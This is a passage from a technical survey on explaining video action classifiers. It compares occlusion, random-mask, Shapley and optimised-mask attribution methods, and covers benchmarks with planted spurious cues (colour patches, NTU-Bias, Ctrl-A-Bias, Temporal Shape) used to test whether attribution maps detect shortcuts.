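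2. Estimate the optical flow, which is the displacement of each point from one frame to the next, and let each anchor drift with it until it leaves the picture.
3. Cover a 16 × 16 square around the anchor in every frame. The squares form a bent tube.
4. Merge each tube with the three whose paths are most similar, so that one mask can hide several parts of the same body.
5. Run the classifier on every masked clip and average the masks, weighting each by the class score that remains. Pixels get high values if the score stays high when they are visible and drops when they are not.

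A faster version estimates the drop from a single gradient, which cuts the time per map from 0.73 to 0.30 seconds. It assumes that occlusion changes the input only slightly, so it has the same saturation problem as gradient methods.

The evidence that moving masks work better is mixed. Uchiyama and colleagues tested a 3D convolutional network on UCF101 clips with boxes around the people, and found that the peak of the map fell inside the box in 68.2% of cases for moving masks and 52.2% for fixed blocks. Gaya-Morey and colleagues found the reverse with three other networks, with 26.7% for moving masks and 40.0% for their own version of fixed blocks, but they used only 30 clips. They point out that optical flow works poorly with camera cuts and with objects that are absent from the first frame. The tubes also run through the whole clip, so they give little information about which frames matter.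 If a logo appears in three frames of a 16-frame clip, a tube that covers it also covers whatever is in that spot in the other thirteen.

### Random masks and surrogate models

Hiding one region at a time can't reveal that some regions matter only in combination. RISE (randomised input sampling for explanation) hides many at once. The video version by Gaya-Morey and colleagues divides a clip into 4 × 7 × 7 = 196 blocks, keeps each block with probability 1/2, blurs the rest and repeats this 1,000 times. A block's score is the average class probability over the runs in which it was visible. Suppose the probability of "golf swing" averages 0.6 when the grass is visible and 0.4 when it is hidden. The grass then scores 0.6, but a patch of irrelevant sky still scores about 0.5, the average over all runs, so only differences between scores are informative.

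LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) also hides about half the regions at random, usually superpixels, but then fits a simple surrogate model to the results:

g(z) = w₀ + Σ_i w_i z_i

where z_i is 1 if region i is visible and 0 if not. The weight w_i is the region's score. In the golf example, the grass gets a weight of about 0.2 and the sky about 0. Unlike RISE scores, these weights can be negative. But a linear formula has no term for interactions, so LIME has to spread the effect of any interaction over the individual weights.

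### When either of two cues is enough

Suppose a classifier's score for "golf swing" is max(a, b), where a is 1 if the swing is visible and b is 1 if the grass is visible. An ordinary golf clip contains both, so the score is 1. Hiding either one alone leaves it at 1, so both occlusion scores are 0, even though hiding both lowers the classifier's score by 1.

Shapley values, from the theory of cooperative games, deal with this by averaging over all the orders in which one could add the parts to an empty clip. If the swing comes first, it adds 1 and the grass adds 0. If the grass comes first, it adds 1 and the swing adds 0. Each gets 1/2 on average. Price and Damen (2020), in *Play Fair*, apply the idea to frames. The value of frame i in a clip X of n frames is

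φ_i = Σ_X′ w(X′) × [f(X′ ∪ {i}) − f(X′)], with w(X′) = (n − |X′| − 1)! |X′|! / n!

The sum runs over every subsequence X′ without frame i, and the frames stay in their original order. The values add up to the class score of the full clip minus that of an empty clip. Price and Damen set the empty clip's score to the frequency of the class in the training data.

But Shapley values, like the integrated gradients in the tennis example, don't show how the cues interact.

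| Score | Drop when one cue goes | Drop when both go | Score with one cue alone | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| max(a, b), either is enough | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| a × b, both are necessary | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| (a + b)/2, each adds half | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |

A Shapley value of 1/2 for the grass shows that it matters, but not whether the classifier needs it, adds it to other evidence, or uses it only when other evidence is missing. A LIME surrogate fitted to all four combinations with equal weight also gives each cue 1/2 in every row.

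The first row describes a shortcut that serves as a backup for a true cue. As long as the swing is clear, removing the grass doesn't change the score, so a researcher who hides one region at a time will conclude that the classifier ignores the grass. But the classifier relies on the grass when motion blur or a passing cart obscures the swing, and it makes an error when someone merely walks across a fairway. A researcher can find such a shortcut by hiding the golfer and comparing the scores with and without the grass. In the example, removing the grass then lowers the score from 1 to 0.

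A milder form of the problem arises whenever researchers measure probabilities. Suppose there are two classes, and the swing and the grass each add 4 to the logit for golf, with no other evidence for either class. The probability of golf is 0.9997 with both cues, 0.982 with one and 0.5 with neither. Hiding only the grass lowers the probability by less than 0.02, although the grass supplies half of the evidence. Hiding either cue lowers the logit by 4, so logits are safer for measuring how much a cue contributes.

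Redundancy is common in video because neighbouring frames look alike. If a logo is visible in all 16 frames and any one of them is enough for the prediction, each frame gets a Shapley value of only 1/16. Price and Damen acknowledge that their method doesn't exploit the similarity between frames. Exact values also take a lot of computation, since the number of subsequences doubles with every frame. Price and Damen estimate that a 49-frame clip would need about 10¹⁴ evaluations, which they reduce to 49,000 by sampling short subsequences and extending them one frame at a time. On 16-frame clips, a version that evaluated less than 19% of the subsequences had a correlation of 0.99 with the exact values.

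The method was tested on Something-Something with a network that compares features of different frames. On average, four of eight frames lowered the score of the correct class. Dropping the four frames with the lowest values raised accuracy by 20%, compared with 8% for Grad-CAM and 7% for integrated gradients. Some gain is expected because the ranking uses the correct label, but all three methods had that advantage.

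### Masks found by optimisation

Instead of trying many masks, one can search for the best one. *STEP* (spatio-temporal extremal perturbation), the method of Li, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Spatio-Temporal Perturbations for Video Attribution*, looks for the part of a clip that best preserves the prediction when everything else is blurred. For a fixed fraction v of the pixels, it finds

M_v = the mask that keeps a fraction v of the clip and maximises p_c(M ⊗ x)

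where p_c is the probability of class c and M ⊗ x is the clip with everything outside the mask blurred. In their experiments, they computed masks for 5%, 10%, 15% and 20% of the clip and added them up. The danger is that an optimiser can find scattered specks that happen to trigger the network, much as adversarial examples do. Li and colleagues therefore penalise masks that don't form compact blobs in space and time. With a blob length of eight frames, this raised the quality of the maps on UCF101 from 0.761 to 0.805, as measured by the insertion score defined below.

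For some clips, the most important 5% was an object in the background, such as the backboard in a basketball clip. This is direct evidence that the network can make a confident prediction from the backboard and a blurred version of everything else, but not that it needed the backboard when the players were visible. If the score is max(a, b), where a and b are the scores each of two cues would produce alone, the smallest mask keeps whichever cue takes up fewer pixels and drops the other. The method may therefore work well for finding small logos, but it could overlook a whole fairway if a golf club is enough for the prediction.

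In *Disentangling Where and When*, Vasu, Raffa and Tadepalli (2026) optimise two masks together, one for appearance within frames and one for which frames to keep. The second mask replaces each discarded frame with the nearest remaining one. On Something-Something and two kitchen video datasets, their masks were about five times sparser than the leading alternatives.

Mänttäri and colleagues learn a mask over time alone, with one value m_t between 0 and 1 for each frame. Their "freeze" operation replaces a masked frame with the one before it:

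x′_t = (1 − m_t) x_t + m_t x′_{t−1}

Gradient descent then minimises

λ₁ Σ_t |m_t| + λ₂ Σ_t |m_t − m_{t−1}|³ + S(x′)

The first term keeps the mask short, the second keeps it in one piece where possible, and the third lowers the class score. On Something-Something, the average mask covered 6.2 of 16 frames for I3D and 9.9 for a convolutional LSTM, which is a recurrent network.

After finding the mask, Mänttäri and colleagues tried reversing the masked frames as well as freezing them. In one clip of a person clapping, I3D's score for the class was 0.999. Freezing lowered it to 0.026, but reversal left it at 0.999, since clapping looks much the same backwards. Comparing the two showed something a single heatmap can't, that I3D's score depended on the movement in those frames but not on its direction. The recurrent network still scored 0.997 after freezing, so it could evidently recognise the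 clip without that movement. But freezing can't reveal reliance on a logo that is visible throughout the clip, because every copied frame contains it too.

### Noise inside the network

*VIBA*, from Solopova, Schmidt and Kolossa (2025), in *Extending Information Bottleneck Attribution to Video Sequences*, removes information from an intermediate layer instead of the clip. If R is the layer's output and ε is random noise with the same mean and variance, the method passes on

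Z = λR + (1 − λ)ε

and chooses λ separately for each position to minimise the classification loss plus β × I(R; Z). The second term measures how much information about R gets through, and β sets its price. Positions where λ stays high are the ones that the network can't do without.

The tests used two deepfake detectors, one for single frames and one for the optical flow between consecutive frames. Adding the noise barely changed their accuracy (from 81.51% to 81.47% and from 79.96% to 79.87%), so the remaining information was enough for the task. Eight people also marked suspicious regions in 27 fake videos. The most commonly marked region appeared in the map in 63% of cases for the first detector and 41% for the second. Solopova and colleagues treat this comparison as a check for spurious correlations, but, as with the boxes on the football clips, a mismatch could also come from an inaccurate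 map. They also chose which layer to add noise to by looking for the clearest heatmaps, which favours maps that people find plausible.

### Sufficient frame subsets

*Sufficient Frame Subsets for Video Understanding* (Wijayasingha, 2026) presents an algorithm for finding which frames are enough on their own to support a classifier's prediction. It removes frames one at a time, always choosing the frame whose removal hurts the prediction least, and fills each gap with the closest earlier frame that remains, or a later one if there is none. After removing every frame, it puts them back in reverse order until the class probability is within 10% of its original value. It then sets this subset aside and repeats the search on the other frames. Ranking the frames of a 16-frame clip takes 135 runs of the classifier.

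The repeated search helps when frames are redundant. If a logo is visible throughout a clip and one frame is enough for the prediction, the algorithm finds many one-frame subsets, whereas Shapley values would give every frame a small share of the credit. On UCF101, the network MC3-18 needed an average of 1.1 of 16 frames, and its accuracy fell only from 85% to 84%, so static cues were enough for nearly all of these predictions. On Something-Something, TimeSformer needed 2.8 of eight frames.

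These subsets can also help explain errors. MC3-18 classified only 20% of the handstand-walking clips correctly and often mistook them for handstand push-ups. The sufficient subsets were mostly single frames that differed in how far the arms were extended, and frames from the two classes looked alike. Wijayasingha suggests that the network doesn't capture enough temporal information to tell the two classes apart. But the method doesn't show which part of a frame matters, and a frame that is sufficient alone may have contributed little when the network had the whole clip.

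### Occluded clips are unlike training clips

Sliding a grey rectangle over a golf course produces clips unlike any the classifier was trained on. The score may drop because the grass is hidden or because the rectangle's sharp edges disturb the network. If the edges are the cause, occlusion wrongly suggests that the classifier relies on the grass. In an example from Li and colleagues, deleting a random 20% of the pixels lowered the class probability more than deleting the 20% that Grad-CAM ranked highest, although the randomly damaged clip was easier for a person to recognise.

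One response is to choose a fill that disturbs the network less. Gaya-Morey and colleagues found that black regions disturbed the networks too much, so they used blur with soft edges. Uchiyama and colleagues describe the option of filling the hidden patch with colours drawn from around it. For missing frames, Wijayasingha measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between predictions before and after filling, which is zero when the predictions are identical. On Something-Something, the divergence was 0.011 when the fill was an earlier frame and 0.019 when it was black. But a small change doesn't prove that a fill is good. Copying a neighbouring frame may change the prediction little because the copy still contains the cue.

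Price and Damen train a small network for each number of frames from one to eight and average the outputs, so they can treat a clip with missing frames as a shorter clip instead of filling the gaps. Wijayasingha objects that the attribution values then explain this modified model, not the original. Retraining on occluded clips, which Li and colleagues tried as a supplementary test, has a similar drawback, since the new network may learn a cue that the old one ignored.

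A simpler safeguard is to hide other regions of the same size and shape and compare the drops. If hiding the grass causes a drop of 0.35 and hiding a random patch of equal area causes a drop of 0.30, there is little evidence that the grass is special. In a related approach, Gaya-Morey and colleagues propose measuring how networks respond to increasing amounts of random damage and adjusting the scores for that response.

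### Removing a cue from the clip or from a layer

Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, report that image classifiers keep using visual cues after their removal. This sounds fatal for occlusion, but the removal that fails takes place inside the network. Wang and Lu ran each classifier on two versions of a photograph, one with a cue and one without. At each layer in turn, they took the internal values at the cue's location from the second run and put them into the first. They then computed

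W = (score with the cue − score after the swap) / (score with the cue − score without the cue)

If W is 1, the swap has the same effect as removing the cue from the photograph. If W is 0, the swap has no effect, because information about the cue has already spread to other parts of the layer. The tests covered a convolutional network and a transformer on two image datasets with known background or object cues. In 86% to 93% of cases, W fell to a low value at some layer and stayed low. The median depth of this drop was between 57% and 66% of the way through the network.

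Wang and Lu kept only the cases in which removing the cue from the photograph itself lowered the class score. Their result therefore gives no reason to distrust a drop in the score after ordinary occlusion. It also doesn't show how often occlusion misses a backup cue, because they excluded those cases. The finding is more relevant to methods that work in late layers. If the information about a watermark has left its original position by then, silencing that position won't remove the watermark's influence, and a map of the layer may mark the wrong place. Researchers have not yet tested whether cues also spread across frames this way in video networks.

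### Deletion, insertion and average drop

Occlusion is also the standard way to evaluate attribution maps, including those made from gradients. The deletion score removes pixels from most to least important and averages the class probability over the steps. A low score is good, because removing the important pixels should sharply lower the probability. The insertion score starts from an empty or blurred clip and restores pixels in the same order, so a high score is good. Average drop uses the map as a soft mask that disturbs less important regions more, then measures how far the prediction falls, so a small drop is good.

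Gaya-Morey and colleagues used these scores to compare six removal methods on 30 clips from each of three datasets (Kinetics-400, UCF101 and a set of everyday activities filmed at home). They tested three networks, all of which had classified every clip correctly. The table gives averages over the networks. Kernel SHAP estimates Shapley values. The last column gives the share of UCF101 clips in which the map's peak fell inside the box around the person.

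| Method | Deletion (low is good) | Insertion (high is good) | Average drop (low is good) | Peak in box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.17 | 0.78 | 21.2% | 30.0% |
| RISE | 0.21 | 0.72 | 3.3% | 35.6% |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.22 | 0.72 | 27.9% | 27.8% |
| Hide one superpixel | 0.29 | 0.67 | 70.2% | 35.6% |
| Sliding block | 0.34 | 0.60 | 35.0% | 40.0% |
| Keep one superpixel | 0.45 | 0.53 | 72.3% | 25.6% |

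LIME does best on deletion and insertion, and RISE does best on average drop. The sliding block does poorly on deletion, but its maps peak on the person most often. Keeping a single superpixel does worst on every measure, probably because a clip that is almost entirely blurred is too unlike the training data. This limits how far one can test for backup cues by showing them alone. Gaya-Morey and colleagues suspect that average drop favours maps that leave more of the clip undisturbed, which may explain part of RISE's lead. They also scored the maps with the same blur they had used to make them, which gives removal methods an advantage over gradient methods.

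Deletion and insertion scores can disagree sharply. Uchiyama and colleagues tested SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of a clip. With one network on UCF101, it had the best deletion score of six methods (0.058) and the worst insertion score (0.357). Li and colleagues compared the two measures and found insertion far more reliable. Random maps beat Grad-CAM on the deletion score. But their test of reliability assumes that real attribution methods should beat random maps, which such measures are partly supposed to establish.

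Even a trustworthy deletion score wouldn't show that a method finds shortcuts. Suppose a clip has four regions, and the classifier's score is 0.7 if the golfer is visible plus 0.3 if the grass, which is the shortcut, is visible. The sky and a logo have no effect. One map ranks the regions golfer, sky, logo, grass. Deleting them in that order gives scores of 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0, an average of 0.225. Another map ranks them sky, grass, golfer, logo, which gives 1, 0.7, 0 and 0, an average of 0.425. The first map's deletion score is lower, and therefore better, although it ranks the grass below two regions that the classifier ignores. A map scores well by ranking the strongest evidence early, and a shortcut may be only the second strongest. The score also doesn't depend on whether the evidence belongs to the action, so a method can do equally well on a classifier that has no shortcut.

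## Datasets with a planted bias as controls

Nobody knows for certain which cues a classifier uses on real clips, so nobody could tell whether the Grad-CAM map of the tennis court was right.

Researchers can create a known answer for checking attribution methods by planting a spurious cue in the training data. They decide where the cue goes and how often it agrees with the label, train a model, and test whether the model relies on the cue. An attribution map is wrong if it misses a cue the model relies on or highlights one the model ignores.

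### Requirements on a planted cue

A planted cue has to meet four conditions before it can serve as a test of attribution:

- **The experimenters know its place and time.** Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, pasted small pictures of clothing onto photographs and planted one of three cues: a coloured square in the top left corner, a type of background, or a tint over the whole image. With the square, one can measure how much of a map falls inside it. The tint covers the clothing too, so no region of the map would be right or wrong.
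- **They can adjust the match rate.** Dembinsky and colleagues trained on images whose cue matched the label 50%, 80% or 95% of the time.
- **The true cue is enough to solve the task.** If the action were unrecognisable without the patch, a model would have no alternative to the patch, and nobody could train a model that solves the task while ignoring it.
- **The model's behaviour proves that it took the shortcut.** The proof has to come from changing the cue and observing the predictions. An attribution map can't supply it, because the map is what the experiment is meant to test.

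### A ten-class example

Suppose a dataset has ten actions, each with its own colour. The experimenters paste a small coloured square into the same corner of every frame. In 90% of the training clips, the square has the action's colour. In the other 10%, it has one of the nine wrong colours, chosen at random. The movement always identifies the action.

The table compares four models on three test sets. On the matched set, the square's colour matches the label 90% of the time, as in training. On the random set, the square is equally likely to be any of the ten colours. On the conflict set, its colour never matches the label. The mixed model is correct when movement and colour indicate the same label. When they indicate different labels, its prediction matches each of them half the time.

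| Model | Matched | Random | Conflict | Predicts the square's class on the conflict set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch only | 90% | 10% | 0% | 100% |
| Mixed | 95% | 55% | 50% | 50% |
| Ideal (movement only) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Random guessing | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

A patch-only model is correct exactly when the patch's colour matches the label, so its accuracy equals the match rate of the test set. More generally, if a model follows the patch in a share r of the clips where the cues disagree, and the movement in the rest of those clips, its accuracy at match rate m is m + (1 − m)(1 − r).

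The patch-only model and the ideal one differ by only ten points on the ordinary test set. They differ much more on the random set, but the patch-only model scores 10% there, the same as a model that has learned nothing. The conflict set distinguishes those two, because the patch-only model scores 0% on it. That is worse than guessing, so something must be leading the model to wrong answers, and the last column identifies what it is.

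Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, ran a similar ten-class test on still images. They drew handwritten digits with textured strokes, where each texture belonged to one digit. They kept ten image representations fixed, most of them from pretrained networks, and trained only a simple classifier on top. These are the averages:

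| Match rate in training | Matched accuracy | Conflict accuracy | Predicts the texture's class on conflict images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 61.7% | 58.9% | 5.1% |
| 50% | 86.1% | 50.5% | 17.4% |
| 75% | 91.2% | 38.3% | 31.3% |
| 100% | 98.7% | 0.5% | 97.5% |

Matched accuracy rises steadily while conflict accuracy falls sharply. At a match rate of 75%, the classifiers on average follow the digit somewhat more often than the texture, so they neither clearly use the cue nor clearly ignore it.

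The strength of a planted cue doesn't grow in proportion to its match rate. Park and colleagues measure it by the information that the cue carries about the label, in bits. With K classes and match rate p, this is

I = log₂ K + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(K − 1))

For ten classes, the formula gives 0 bits at a match rate of 10%, 0.74 at 50%, 2.54 at 90% and 3.32 at 100%. A match rate of 0% is still informative, because a colour that is always wrong rules out one class.

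A published match rate can also differ from the actual one. *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning* (2026) plants coloured borders around images, gives a set share of them the correct colour, and picks only from the incorrect colours for the rest. Other experimenters pick the remaining colours from the full set, including the correct one, so with ten colours a stated strength of 90% gives an actual match rate of 91%.

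### Positive and negative controls

An evaluation needs both a positive control, which is a model known to use the planted cue, and a negative control, which is a model known not to use it. For example, if the cue is a square in the top left corner of each clip, a method that highlights that corner for every model will appear to work on a model that relies only on the square. The failure can be detected only by testing the method on a model that ignores the square, where it will still highlight the corner.

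A method can be a poor detector even if it fails on only some models. For example, it might mark the square for 80% of models that use it and 70% of models that don't. If half of all models use the square, a mark then raises the probability that a given model uses it from 50% to only 53%. If the method marked the square for only 5% of the models that don't use it, the probability would rise to 94%.

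The two controls should process the same clips, with the square visible. Training the same network on clips whose squares have random colours can provide a negative control, because the network learns that the square is uninformative. Training on clips with no squares is riskier, because the network first processes a square during the test, and its response to an unfamiliar object is hard to predict.

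For still images, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, set numerical limits for both controls. They planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in a single class, using X-rays and photographs of dogs. They then computed a spurious score:

score = P(f(x with the cue) = j, given f(x) ≠ j)

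The class that had the cue in training is j. The score is the probability that adding the cue to an image not already predicted as j changes the prediction to j. Models with a score above 0.85 counted as positive controls, and those with a score below 0.1 for every class and all three cues counted as negative controls.

These thresholds exclude models that rely partially on a cue, but a model can still pass if the cue affects its score without changing its label. The earlier golf classifier, which scored clips as 1.2 × movement + 1.0 × scene, would get a spurious score of zero because changing the scene never changed its label. It would be a bad negative control, since the experimenters would count an attribution map that correctly highlighted the grass as a false alarm.

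Comparing logits as well as labels would expose this classifier. So would showing it the scene alone, because the scene would determine its label. Dembinsky and colleagues used such inputs, testing each model on the clothing without the cue and on the cue without the clothing. *Norm-Hierarchy Transitions in Representation Learning* includes a similar test, with coloured borders around plain grey. The weakness of these inputs, as with heavily occluded clips, is that they look unlike anything in the training set.

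Planting a cue in only one class also changes what counts as a correct map. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) tested a patch associated with dogs by pasting it onto pictures of ships and checking whether the model called them dogs. A model that has learned this shortcut can also treat the absence of a patch as evidence against "dog", and a map that highlights an empty corner can then be correct. Adebayo and colleagues therefore advise computing attributions for the class the suspected cue accompanies, on images that contain the cue. The ten-class design largely avoids the problem because every clip has a square.

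### Why a planted cue may go unlearned

When a cue matches the label in every training clip, a rule based on the cue and a rule based on the true content make the same predictions on those clips, so their training error is the same. Which rule the network learns depends partly on which is easier to learn.

*Intervention, Not Shared Latents* (Xu, Zeng and Paisley, 2026) demonstrates this with moving digits. In each clip, a handwritten digit moves in one of eight directions. In training, each direction has its own colour, while the digit's identity and starting position are irrelevant. The network has to predict the sound that belongs to the direction, and a prediction counts as correct if the closest sound is the right one. With eight classes, guessing gives an accuracy of 0.125.

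Xu and colleagues then tested the network on clips with random colours:

| Motion | Accuracy with training colours | Accuracy with random colours |
|---|---|---|
| Easy (long path, no noise) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Hard (short path, noisy frames) | 1.00 | 0.21 |

The colour was equally predictive in both settings, but the network relied on it only when the motion was hard to read. Even the hard motion was readable, since a second version of the network, trained to give the same output when a clip is recoloured, reached 0.995 on the hard clips with random colours. The two networks are close to an ideal set of controls, because one mostly uses the colour and the other hardly does.

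The result supports the claim that difficulty matters, but doesn't show which kind, because the hard setting has both a shorter path and more noise. A long path may also make the direction visible in a single frame. In a companion experiment with a coloured blob, Xu and colleagues intended that only the change between frames would reveal the direction. But the blob starts within 0.35 units of the centre on each axis and has moved at least 0.96 units by the last frame. Its final vertical position is between −0.35 and 0.35 if it moves right, and at least 0.33 if it moves diagonally up and right, so one late frame is nearly enough to tell these directions apart. If the digits start in a similar range, the network may have solved much of the easy task from position, which is a static cue. Testing a classifier on single frames would show whether this was possible.

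Training time also matters if the match is imperfect. At a match rate of 90%, a model that uses only the patch gets one training clip in ten wrong, so training keeps pushing it towards the true cue. Xu and colleagues measured this in a simplified task with short lists of numbers instead of videos. At a cue strength of 99%, the error on data with random cues fell from 0.0519 after 400 training steps to 0.0015 after 6,000. At 100%, it rose from 0.1046 to 0.1320. With the 99% cue, an experimenter could therefore get a positive control by stopping early, or something close to a negative control by training longer.

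The type of cue also matters. In the clothing images, Dembinsky and colleagues found that a convolutional network scored better on the coloured square alone than on the clothing alone, even when the square had matched the label in only half of the training images. The background and the tint had this effect only at high match rates.

The order of training also matters. Park and colleagues first trained networks on photographs with texture overlays that matched the label only 10% of the time. These networks classified 30.5% of conflict images correctly. After one more pass through training data in which texture strongly predicted the label, they classified 4.7% correctly, and after 48 passes they classified none correctly. A model that qualifies as a negative control can therefore stop being one after a little fine-tuning.

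If the model never learned to use the planted patch, an attribution map that leaves the patch blank is correct. Experimenters who skip the behavioural test may therefore count a correct map as a failure.

### Temporal Shape: a control for dynamic cues

The blob experiment shows how easily static information can leak into a task about motion. *Recur, Attend or Convolve?* (Broomé, Pokropek and colleagues, 2021) introduced the Temporal Shape dataset to prevent this. Each clip has 20 greyscale frames of 64 × 64 pixels, in which a small object traces a circle, line, arc, spiral or rectangle. The task is to name the path. The object's appearance is unrelated to the label, and the path varies in starting position, angle, direction, size and speed.

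The dataset has four versions, in which the object is a square two pixels wide, a square five pixels wide, a handwritten digit on black, or a handwritten digit on a noisy background. The paths belong to the same five classes in each version, so a model trained on one version and tested on another has to apply what it learned about paths to an object that looks different.

Broomé and colleagues trained small versions of a 3D convolutional network, a recurrent convolutional LSTM and the transformer TimeSformer. They used 4,000 training clips and repeated the experiment at ten network sizes with five random seeds each. When trained on the two-pixel square, the 3D network generally did best on that square and the five-pixel one, but the recurrent network outperformed it on the digits. None of the three performed well on the noisy background. When the networks were trained on the noisy version,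 TimeSformer was the most robust.

These results show that a network can learn a dynamic task and still depend on how the moving object looks. For testing attribution methods, the dataset is close to a negative control for static cues. Chance accuracy is 20%. A model that scores far above this must combine information from several frames, so an attribution map that credits only one frame would be suspect.

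Temporal Shape has no planted shortcut, though adding one would be simple. If the object's brightness indicated its path in 90% of training clips, the dataset would contain a static spurious cue alongside the dynamic true one. A flicker whose rate indicated the path would add a dynamic spurious cue instead. The unmodified dataset may also permit dynamic shortcuts, since its design is meant to rule out only static ones. For instance, a model might separate lines from circles by checking whether the object returns to its starting point, without learning either shape.

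### A planted bias in training data: NTU-Bias

The term "synthetic control" can refer to two different experiments. In one, researchers plant a bias in the training data and train a new model on it, so they know which shortcut the model could learn. In the other, they test an existing model on clips that differ in a single factor. This measures how the model responds to that factor, but they usually don't know how strongly the factor correlated with the labels in the training data.

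*Privacy Beyond Pixels* (Fioresi, Dave and Shah, 2025) introduced NTU-Bias, a dataset with a gender bias planted in its training data. It uses real footage from NTU RGB+D 60, in which 40 people perform 60 everyday actions. Fioresi and colleagues first balanced the number of men and women, and the number of clips of each per action. They then selected training clips so that 95% showed men in every action except brushing hair, where 95% showed women. This version is called NTU-Bias-F, and a second version, NTU-Bias-M, swaps the genders.

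| Training set | Accuracy on women | Accuracy on men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTU-Bias-F (most actions 95% men) | 46.78% | 56.20% | 9.42 points |
| NTU-Bias-M (most actions 95% women) | 55.23% | 50.23% | 5.00 points |

In the mirrored design, the disadvantage shifts to the other group when the ratio is reversed, which is good evidence that the planted imbalance causes most of it. If the effects of the ratio and of any other difference between the groups simply add up, the ratio accounts for about 7.2 points in each version. The remaining 2.2 points would be a disadvantage for women regardless of the ratio.

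It is less clear that the gap comes from a shortcut. The 95% figure is the share of one gender within an action, and gender predicts the action much less reliably than that. In NTU-Bias-F, women appear in 95% of the clips of brushing hair and 5% of the clips of each of the other 59 actions. If every action has the same number of clips, brushing hair makes up 0.95 / (0.95 + 59 × 0.05), or about 24%, of all clips of women. A model that labelled every woman as brushing her hair would therefore mislabel about three quarters of the training clips of women.

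A simpler explanation is that the training data contains few women performing most of the actions, so the model recognises those actions less well when women perform them. To distinguish this from a shortcut, one would check how often the model misclassifies women doing other things as brushing their hair, which the accuracies alone don't show.

NTU-Bias is also poorly suited to testing attribution maps, because the cues to gender, such as face, hair, clothes and build, are all on the person performing the action. A map that highlights the person could equally come from a model that recognises the movement or from one that relies on gender.

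### One factor varied at test time: Ctrl-A-Bias

Băltărețu, Benschop and van Gemert (2026), in *Identifying Ethical Biases in Action Recognition Models*, tested existing models instead. They rendered 8,400 clips with BEDLAM, a system for simulating realistic human bodies in motion. Their dataset, Ctrl-A-Bias, has one clip for every combination of 7 skin textures, 20 actions, 10 motions per action, 2 camera positions and 3 backgrounds, so some clips differ only in the person's skin texture.

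They ran five models trained on Kinetics-400 and dropped two, X3D and Slow, whose accuracy on the rendered clips was close to guessing. For the other three, they chose the camera position and background that gave the best accuracy for each action. For each pair of skin textures, they then computed the divergence rate, the share of motions whose predicted label changes when only the skin texture changes.

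All three models changed some of their predictions. In one example, the label for a cartwheel changed to capoeira, an Afro-Brazilian martial art, when the person's skin was darker. TC-CLIP had the highest accuracy but also the highest divergence rates.

Băltărețu and colleagues also tested whether some pairs of skin textures caused significantly more changes in prediction than others. Several pairs did at first, but nearly all of these differences were no longer significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. The test only compared texture pairs with one another. Changing the skin did cause the changes in prediction, because the clips in each pair were otherwise identical.

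A changed prediction is still weak evidence of a shortcut based on skin colour, because the model may be sensitive to any small change in the image. Xu and colleagues found this kind of sensitivity in MMAudio, a pretrained model that generates sound for silent video. Removing the colour from 24 videos changed the type of sound in 62% of runs, but random noise of the same magnitude changed it in 60%, so the first result is weak evidence that the model relies on colour. A similar comparison would strengthen Ctrl-A-Bias. For example, one could change the colour of the person's shirt by about as much as the skin changes and check whether the label changes as often.

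The choice of background may also have hidden some effects. An autumn park pushed the models towards labels such as golf whatever the person was doing. To limit this, Băltărețu and colleagues gave each action the background on which the models did best. This is reasonable for isolating the effect of skin, but it probably makes predictions more stable, because the scene more often supports the correct label. Backgrounds that conflict with the action being performed would be a harder test.

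### What each kind of material gives up

Rendered scenes can repeat a motion exactly, whereas real actors never perform a cartwheel in exactly the same way twice. Băltărețu and colleagues avoided AI-generated video because it might introduce unintended changes. However, rendered clips differ from real ones. Two of their five models barely worked on the rendered clips, and the researchers acknowledge that limited realism may have hidden biases in the other three. The motions are also limited to those in a motion-capture library.

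Planting a bias by selecting clips from real footage, as in NTU-Bias, keeps every clip natural. But experimenters can use only cues that the footage already contains, and they must discard many clips to reach a strong bias ratio.

Editing real footage gives more control but leaves traces of the editing. Broomé and colleagues trained networks on Diving48, about 18,000 dives in 48 classes, and tested them on clips with the background blurred and on clips with the diver covered by a plain box. A 3D network and a recurrent network, both with 50% accuracy on the original clips, fell to about 12% with the background blurred. With the diver covered, they scored about 10% and 7%, respectively. Guessing would give 2%.

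This suggests that the background helps to identify dives, but each drop has more than one possible explanation. The networks may have done badly on the diver alone because they lacked the background, or because the blurred surroundings were unlike those in training. The clips without a visible diver also leak information, since the box moves with the diver and its path may help to identify the dive. Dembinsky and colleagues guarded against a similar leak when they removed clothing from training images by covering each item with a circle, so that the edge of the hole would not reveal the item's shape.

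Geometric shapes give experimenters the most control, since they can specify every pixel and set the difficulty of the true cue. But Broomé and colleagues needed only three-layer networks for Temporal Shape, and success on a white dot against a black background doesn't show that an attribution method can handle crowds, camera cuts or moving shadows.

Pasting a coloured square onto ordinary action clips keeps the natural movement and scenery, and the experimenters know exactly where the cue is. But a flat patch of colour in a fixed corner is probably easier for a network to learn, and for an attribution method to find, than a natural cue such as a fairway or a player's shirt.

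## Whether the methods find a planted cue

Nearly all tests of attribution on models with a planted cue use photographs, medical scans or text, and there is almost no direct evidence from video. In the image tests, attribution maps usually mark a visible cue that the model relies on, but they often also mark the cue when the model ignores it. The maps rarely reveal a cue that the reader did not already suspect.

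### Scoring a map against the cue

A planted cue comes with a mask C, the set of pixels that the cue occupies in each frame. Let a(p) be the map's score for pixel p, with negative scores set to zero. Three measures compare the map with the mask:

- The attribution share is the sum of a(p) inside C divided by the sum over the whole clip.
- Pointing accuracy is the share of clips in which the map's highest score falls inside C.
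- Overlap is |B ∩ C| / |B ∪ C|, where B is the set of highest-scoring pixels, for example the top 5%.

Overlap depends on the size of B. If the cue covers 2% of the clip and B covers 5%, even a map that marks the entire cue scores only 0.4.

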